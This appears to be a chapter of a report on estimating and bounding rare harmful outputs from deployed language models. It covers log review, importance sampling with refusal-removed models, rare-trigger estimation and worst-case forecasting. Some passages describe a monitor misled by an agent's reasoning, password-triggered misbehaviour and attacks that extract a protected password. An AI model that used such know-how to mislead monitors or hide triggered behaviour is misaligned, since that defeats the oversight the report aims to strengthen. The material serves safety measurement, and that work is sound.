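Tian and colleagues tested hierarchical summarisation directly on CUAHarm, the benchmark of malicious computer tasks described earlier. An agent that copies a folder of pictures may be backing them up or preparing to steal them, and a monitor that sees the surrounding actions has a better chance of telling which. Detection improved by 3.9 percentage points when Claude 3.7 Sonnet was both the agent and the monitor.

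That is two more tasks detected out of 52. If summarisation caught two tasks that the original method missed, and missed none that it caught, a method no better than the original would do as well by luck one time in four. A revised version of the paper reports improvements of up to 13%, with a larger gain for the stronger monitor. If the 13% means percentage points, the gain is about seven tasks, which is harder to attribute to luck. Adding 13 points to the benchmark's average detection rate of 77% would still leave about a tenth of the tasks undetected.

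More context can also mislead a monitor. One CUAHarm task required the agent to overheat a computer's processor until the machine shut down. A monitor that received only the commands classified them as harmful, but one that also received the agent's reasoning classified them as a legitimate stress test. A summary that records the user's apparent intent could give a monitor the same innocent explanation.

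These results support using summaries to find harm, especially harm spread over many interactions. No one has measured how often the full process misses severe cases, so the results cannot be used to set an upper limit on the harm that remains.

### Reading the originals beneath the summaries

A developer can bound the frequency of harmful outputs by drawing outputs at random from the log, regardless of what their summaries say, and having people read the originals. Reading a random sample of summaries would bound only the frequency of harmful outputs whose summaries mention the harm.

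Anthropic's reviewers already read some interactions at random, but only after a report has raised suspicion. Doing this for every report would give a bound on H. In the running example, reviewers could read one randomly chosen output from each of the 500,000 reports, which would give every harmful output a one-in-200 chance of being read. If reviewers found no harm and made no mistakes, H would be at most 597 at 95% confidence, whether the harmful outputs came from one user or many.

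Reading all 200 outputs beneath each of 2,500 randomly chosen reports would take the same time. As with sampling whole conversations, the bound would be much looser, at about 119,000.

As with a classifier's flags, the developer can set aside any harmful outputs the summaries have revealed and add them to the bound afterwards.

This approach is slow for long interactions. An all-text interaction of 200,000 tokens contains roughly 150,000 words and would take about ten hours to read at 250 words a minute. Reviewers could save time by using the summary as a guide, but they might then miss the same passage it omitted. A language model could read the sampled originals instead, but the bound would have to account for that model's recall.

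Having people read a random sample also conflicts with the privacy that Clio is meant to protect, because they would have to open conversations that show no sign of misuse. Sumers and colleagues cite privacy and the volume of traffic as reasons not to have people review unflagged interactions. If a developer let reviewers open only 10,000 of the month's 100 million outputs and all 10,000 were harmless, it could certify that H was at most about 30,000.

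## Estimating harm probabilities too small to observe directly

A developer who can run the model can also generate new replies to a chosen prompt and see how often they are harmful. This adds evidence about future outputs but does not change H for a past month. In the experiment described earlier, Angell and colleagues sampled 10,000 answers per request instead of one, which raised the share of requests that drew a harmful answer from 1.6% to 74.0% for Llama-3.1-8B. Repeated sampling also changed which model looked safer. Llama-3.1-8B answered fewer requests harmfully than Qwen2.5-7B until the researchers had sampled about 1,000 answers per request, after which it answered more of them harmfully.

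The experiment used over 3 million answers per model, yet it reveals little about probabilities below one in 10,000. By the rule of three, 10,000 harmless answers to a prompt only show that its probability of harm is below about 3 in 10,000. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* (2022) estimates that measuring a probability of one in a billion to within 10% takes 100 billion samples.

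### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws replies from an altered model that misbehaves more often, then corrects for the alteration. For a given prompt, let P(x) be the probability that the original model gives the reply x, and Q(x) the probability that the altered model gives it. Let h(x) be 1 if the reply is harmful and 0 otherwise. The original model's probability of harm is

Σ P(x) h(x) = Σ Q(x) × [P(x)/Q(x)] × h(x).

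The left side is an average over the original model's replies, and the right side is an average over the altered model's. The developer can therefore draw k replies from the altered model and calculate

estimate = (1/k) Σ [P(x_i)/Q(x_i)] × h(x_i).

Each reply x from the altered model gets the weight P(x)/Q(x), which is its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. If the alteration makes a harmful reply 1,000 times more likely, that reply counts as 1/1,000. The Horvitz–Thompson estimator for logged outputs uses the same principle. The estimate is right on average as long as the altered model can produce every harmful reply that the original can.

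Suppose a prompt has only two possible harmful replies. Reply A gives the dangerous information at once, and reply B gives a warning first.

| Reply | Probability under the original model | Probability under the altered model | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 in 10 million | 5% | 0.000004 |
| B | 8 in 10 million | 20% | 0.000004 |

The true probability of harm is one in a million. Of 1,000 replies from the altered model, about 250 are harmful. Each harmful reply has a weight of 0.000004, so the estimate is 250 × 0.000004/1,000, or one in a million. Its standard error is about 5% of the true value. Ordinary sampling would need about 333 million replies to be as precise.

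The ideal altered model would give only harmful replies, in the same relative proportions as the original model gives them. Every weight would then equal the probability the developer wants to know, so a single reply would be enough to find it. But building such a model requires already knowing that probability, so practical methods try to approximate the ideal model.

### Making a model misbehave

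Angell and colleagues alter a model by changing its internal activity as it writes. They find a direction associated with refusing by comparing the model's average activity on 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests, then remove part of that direction. Removing more makes harmful replies more common, but it also makes the altered model less like the original, so the weights vary more. They can limit this problem by blending the two models' probabilities at each token, or by letting the altered model write only the first few tokens and the original write the rest.

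They search for the best combination of these settings using 10% of the requests, then use one altered model for all the requests. The method requires access to the model's weights, which outside evaluators of commercial models usually lack.

The paper reports that importance sampling matches ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer replies. For example, it can estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000 from 500 replies, whereas 500 ordinary replies would have a 5% chance of including a harmful one. In the main comparison, 1,000 weighted replies per request gave results close to those from 10,000 ordinary replies for most requests. The method was also at least as accurate as ordinary sampling for measuring flattery and invented facts in answers to harmless questions, and its advantage was greatest where these were rarest.

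However, the main comparison leaves out every request that produced no harmful replies in 10,000 ordinary samples, which was about 73% of the requests for Phi-4. Developers most need another method for these requests, but ordinary sampling cannot show whether the estimates for them are right. The 10- to 20-fold saving therefore applies to probabilities that ordinary sampling can still measure. The estimate of 5 × 10⁻¹² for one request to Phi-4 is about 20 million times smaller than one in 10,000, which is roughly the lowest probability that 10,000 replies could reveal. The researchers did use ordinary sampling to check some of the paraphrases with the highest estimates, and harmful replies appeared about as often as predicted.

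### When the altered model misses a kind of failure

Importance sampling can give a precise-looking estimate that is far too low. Suppose removing refusals also removes warnings, so that the altered model gives reply A 25% of the time and reply B only once in 10 million. A now has a weight of 0.0000008. A sample of 1,000 replies would contain about 250 copies of A and almost certainly none of B, so the estimate would be about 2 in 10 million, a fifth of the true probability.

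The formula is still right on average, but only because of very rare runs. About one run in 10,000 includes B, which has a weight of 8, and the estimate then jumps to 0.8%, 8,000 times the true probability. The other 9,999 runs give nearly the same estimate, so repeating the calculation would probably make the developer more confident in the wrong answer.

*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this problem "under-coverage". It aims for an altered model that raises the probability of every harmful reply by a similar factor, which keeps the weights stable. *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (2020), which studies simulations of safety-critical systems, warns that such underestimates can go undetected. Checking the weights in a sample is therefore a poor safeguard, because the replies whose weights cause the problem are missing from it.

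### What a certified bound would need

To turn the estimate into a certified bound, the developer needs a limit on the weight of every harmful reply, including those that never appeared. A common way to get this limit is to draw some of the replies from the original model. If a fair coin toss decides whether the original or the altered model produces each reply, every reply is at least half as likely as under the original model alone, so no weight can exceed 2. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) uses a mixture of this kind to certify how often a system fails from a given set of starting conditions.

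The resulting bound is valid but loose. If k replies from the mixture are all harmless, the mixture's probability of harm is at most about 3/k, so the original model's is at most about 6/k. This is twice the bound from k ordinary replies, because only half of the mixture's replies come from the original model. Finding harmful replies with tiny weights does not tighten the bound, since a harmful reply that only the original model gives could have a probability of nearly 6/k and still be absent from the sample.

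The coin flip must determine which model writes the whole reply. If the developer blends the two models equally at every token, each token can multiply the weight by up to 2, and a 100-token reply could have a weight of 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling* (2022) describes the same difficulty in simulations with many time steps. Angell and colleagues blend at every token, which ensures that the altered model can produce any reply the original can but does not keep the weights small.

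A tighter bound than ordinary sampling gives requires an upper limit below 1 on the weights of harmful replies. If the developer could prove that the alteration makes every harmful reply at least 1,000 times more likely, no harmful reply could have a weight above 1/1,000. A sample of 6,000 replies, all harmless, would then limit the probability of harm for that prompt to 5 in 10 million. Ordinary sampling would need 6 million harmless replies to give the same bound. None of the work on language models described here provides such a proof.

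In *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems*, Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021) estimate bounds on the probability of failure for systems such as self-driving cars. They train a neural network to recognise the conditions that cause failure, then direct the sampling towards the most likely of these conditions. It is not clear what would correspond to them among a language model's possible replies.

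### Rare inputs and hidden triggers

The methods described so far fix the prompt and look for rare replies. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied the reverse case, in which the model always gives its most likely next token and only rare inputs produce an unwanted token. Much of the later work builds on their paper.

"Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models" tests estimation methods on small models with one, two or four layers, using eight kinds of artificial input, such as random English words. The targets for each model and kind of input were 256 output tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, measured with 4.3 billion random inputs. Each method had only about 65,000 runs of the model, too few for random sampling to find most of the targets even once.

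They compared importance sampling, which searches for inputs that trigger the token and weights them as before, with "activation extrapolation", which estimates the probability without searching for such inputs. The main version of activation extrapolation records the model's internal state on ordinary inputs, splits each state into two uncorrelated parts, and pairs every first part with every second part. This turns 65,000 real states into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, and the estimate is the share of these that would produce the token.

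Both approaches did better than random sampling, and importance sampling did best. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), where Wu and Hilton did the work, is still interested in the other approach because some triggers may be impossible to find. It gives the example of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a particular hash, but treating the hashes as random gives a good estimate of that hash's probability. An AI system that misbehaved only when given a secret password would pose a similar problem for importance sampling.

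Activation extrapolation treats the two parts of the internal state as independent, but the method only ensures that they are uncorrelated, so the error in its estimate has no proven limit. The experiments were also limited to single tokens, which ARC notes a developer could block with a filter.

### Scoring the estimates

Comparing these methods requires a measure of error that works for very small probabilities. Under ordinary squared error, an estimate of zero for a one-in-a-million event looks almost perfect. Wu and Hilton used the Itakura–Saito loss, which depends on the ratio t of the true probability to the estimate:

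loss = t − ln t − 1.

The loss is zero for a perfect estimate, 6.7 for one ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high, so it penalises underestimates, which give false reassurance, more heavily. An estimate of zero has an infinite loss, and several methods often produced zeros. Wu and Hilton therefore adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that a developer would not know the true probabilities. They propose a loss that stays finite at zero. If c is the true probability, it is

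loss = ∫ (u − c)(u + d)^(−s) du, from u = c to the estimate.

The small constant d keeps the loss finite, and s sets the penalty for underestimates. When d is 0 and s is 2, this is the Itakura–Saito loss. When s is 1.5, an estimate ten times too low is penalised as much as one ten times too high.

The choice of s can change which method performs best. Parulekar and Liu adapted multilevel splitting, an existing method for estimating the probability of rare events, to language models' internal states. The method breaks a rare event into a series of less rare steps. If a tenth of the states pass the first threshold, a tenth of those pass the second, and so on through six thresholds, the probability is one in a million. When underestimates and overestimates are penalised about equally, this method outperformed Wu and Hilton's activation extrapolation on the one- and four-layer models, and the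 two performed almost equally well on the two-layer model. When underestimates are penalised much more heavily, activation extrapolation could perform better because it tends to overestimate.

Parulekar and Liu suggest that a cautious auditor may prefer the method that tends to overestimate. That reduces the risk of false reassurance, but it doesn't make the result an upper bound, because a method that overestimates on average can still underestimate the probability the auditor needs to know.

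### Other ways to reach rare replies

Some newer methods do not need an altered model that covers every failure. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that samples only from the original model. It starts many replies, pauses at intervals, and shifts effort towards the unfinished replies that seem most likely to become harmful. In the usual form of this technique, one such reply with a weight of 1/1,000 might be replaced by ten copies with a weight of 1/10,000 each, which continue in different ways. The total weight stays the same, so the estimate remains unbiased. However, if nothing early in a reply hints at later harm, the method has no basis for copying it and will probably miss it.

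Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, borrow a technique from physics. They repeatedly cut a reply partway through, let the model rewrite the rest, and keep or reject the change according to a rule that favours replies with the rare property. They repeat this with the rule favouring the property more or less strongly, then combine the results. They tested the method by estimating how often a model trained on children's stories writes text that is hard to read, so the test offers no direct evidence about harm. They calculate confidence intervals by resampling the replies they generated, so the intervals cannot account for a kind of reply that the search never reached.

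Pernice and Aranguri, of MIT and the AI company Goodfire, blend Qwen 3 4B with a version whose refusals have been removed, and measure how often each blend complies with a harmful request. In their data, the logarithm of the compliance rate falls roughly in a straight line as the blend approaches the original model. If three evenly spaced blends comply 10%, 1% and 0.1% of the time, and the original is one more step along, extending the line gives a predicted rate of 0.01% for the original.

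Pernice and Aranguri tested the method on requests that the original model had refused 100 times in a row, to see whether it could pick out those the model would comply with at least once in 100,000 attempts. The method did this as well as ordinary sampling while using up to 30 times fewer replies, and it also beat importance sampling. But the test measures only whether the method ranks requests correctly, so estimates that were all 100 times too low would get the same score. The importance sampling in the comparison also drew from the version without refusals without the blending and tuning that Angell and colleagues use to steady the weights. Pernice and Aranguri acknowledge that the straight line is an observed pattern that may not hold elsewhere.

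### Forecasting from the worst test queries

A developer can also use the pattern among test queries to predict how bad the worst query will be after release. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* starts with the probability of harm for each of m test queries. In this method only, p stands for the probability of harm on one query. The forecast has four steps:

1. Convert each p to a score, −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
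2. Take the ten highest scores. The highest marks the top 1/m of queries, the second highest the top 2/m, and so on.
3. Fit a straight line, log(share of queries) = a × score + b.
4. For a deployment of n queries, find the score at which the share is 1/n, which is −(log n + b)/a, and convert it back to a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, which describes how the largest values in a sample behave. For many distributions, the share of values above a high threshold falls exponentially as the threshold rises. With this score, each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −log p for the worst query by the same factor.

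Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries the line gives a probability of one in a million (10⁻⁶) for the top 1% of queries and one in 10,000 (10⁻⁴) for the top 0.1%. The exponent goes from −6 to −4, so each further tenfold reduction in the top fraction multiplies the exponent by two-thirds.

| Number of queries | Probability of harm on the worst query | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% | Test |
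| 1,000 | 0.01% | Test |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1.7% | Forecast |
| 100 million | 30% | Forecast |

The last row uses the running example's scale, which is 100,000 times the size of the test. Anthropic's researchers checked forecasts only up to about 1,000 times the size of the test, although they expect the method to extend further.

The researchers tested the method with requests for information about ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 test queries to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to forecast 90,000. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been far off. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores had an average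 error of 2.4 powers of ten.

Most of these tests defined harm as the model giving one particular sentence, because its probability takes little compute to calculate. This leaves out every other way of giving the same information. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled whole replies and counted any that contained a telltale word. The average error for the worst query was only a factor of about 1.5. Angell and colleagues suggest using importance-sampling estimates as the forecast's inputs instead. They used 30% of their paraphrased requests to predict the worst cases among the other 70%, with good results, but this extrapolates by little more than a factor of two.

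The same approach can forecast the chance of at least one harmful reply in n queries, which is closer to what people monitoring a model want to know. The average error for these forecasts was 1.3 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 20.

### Why the forecast is not a bound

Even a perfect forecast of a deployment's worst query would be too low more often than not. The forecast gives the level that one query in n exceeds, so a deployment of n queries contains one such query on average and has about a 63% chance of containing at least one. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, therefore point out that the forecast is not an upper limit on the worst case.

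If the fitted line were exactly right, a developer could get a 95% limit by forecasting for a deployment with about 20 times as many queries. In the example above, this would raise the figure for 100,000 queries from 1.7% to about 9%. But the line is uncertain, and the 9% figure does not include that uncertainty.

Anthropic's forecasts were too low only 34% of the time, well below 63%, so they tended to be higher than the level they were meant to predict. Schwarzer and Niekum explain this by proving that fitting a line to the ten highest scores produces forecasts that are too high on average in typical cases, including forecasts for 100 times as many queries. The fitting method causes this bias whatever the model, though the shape of the distribution can add to it or partly offset it.

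The forecast can still be much too low if the test misses a small group of queries with a high failure rate. Schwarzer and Niekum built such a case with an AI agent that navigates a grid. Layouts full of traps were so rare that a test had about an 86% chance of including none (0.15 expected on average), while a deployment had about a 95% chance of including at least one (about three expected). When a test included none, the forecast relied on a line fitted only to ordinary layouts, which could not reveal the dangerous ones.

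The same problem appeared in a small language model instructed to keep a password secret. In one illustration, the forecast gave the worst prompt a 35% chance of extracting the password, but the true figure was 93%. The worst prompts came from an automated search for attacks, and the test contained only milder ones.

Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model so that its failures become easier to forecast. Without further restriction, this training can succeed by making the model worse. In the password illustration, the forecast risk rose to 97.8% and the true risk to 98.3%. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore blocked any change that would raise a risk. In the main experiment, the forecast's squared error then fell about 60-fold, and the worst prompt's chance of success also fell greatly. The models were small and the researchers designed the rare groups themselves, so it is unknown whether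 the training would help with groups that arise naturally.

### From test prompts to users' prompts

Most of these methods cover only the prompts the developer chose to test.

| Method | Result | Prompts covered |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary repeated sampling | Bound | Each prompt tested |
| Importance sampling, as used by Angell and colleagues | Estimate | Each prompt tested |
| Importance sampling with a proven limit on the weights | Bound | Each prompt tested |
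| Weighted ensembles and physics-based sampling | Estimate | Each prompt tested |
| Blending with a less safe model | Estimate by extrapolation | Each prompt tested |
| The methods of Wu and Hilton and Parulekar and Liu | Estimate | Artificial inputs that follow a known formula |
| Extrapolation from the worst queries | Forecast | Users' prompts, if the test queries are a random sample of them |

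A developer could extend the estimates to real traffic by drawing prompts at random from the log and averaging their estimates. This works well if the risk is spread evenly across prompts. If every prompt in the running example had a 5-in-10-million chance of a harmful reply, an accurate estimate for any one of them would also be an accurate estimate of p.

Real prompts differ greatly, however, as Angell and colleagues found even among paraphrases of a single request. Suppose the 50 harmful outputs came from 10,000 unusual prompts, each with a 0.5% chance of a harmful reply, while all the other prompts were safe. A random sample of 1,000 prompts would have a 90% chance of including none of the unusual ones. In that case, the estimate of p would be zero even if the estimate for each sampled prompt were perfect.

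Harm probabilities are also harder to estimate for conversations and agents, because later prompts depend on the model's earlier replies. Angell and colleagues suggest simulating the user, but the estimate's accuracy would then depend on how closely the simulation matches real users.

Precise estimates for each prompt may not improve a certified bound on p. Suppose the developer draws 1,000 prompts at random and proves that none of them can produce harm. The developer can then be 95% confident that no more than 0.3% of all prompts are dangerous, but each of those might produce harm every time. The upper bound on p is therefore 300,000 per 100 million, the same as from reading 1,000 randomly chosen outputs in the log and finding no harm.
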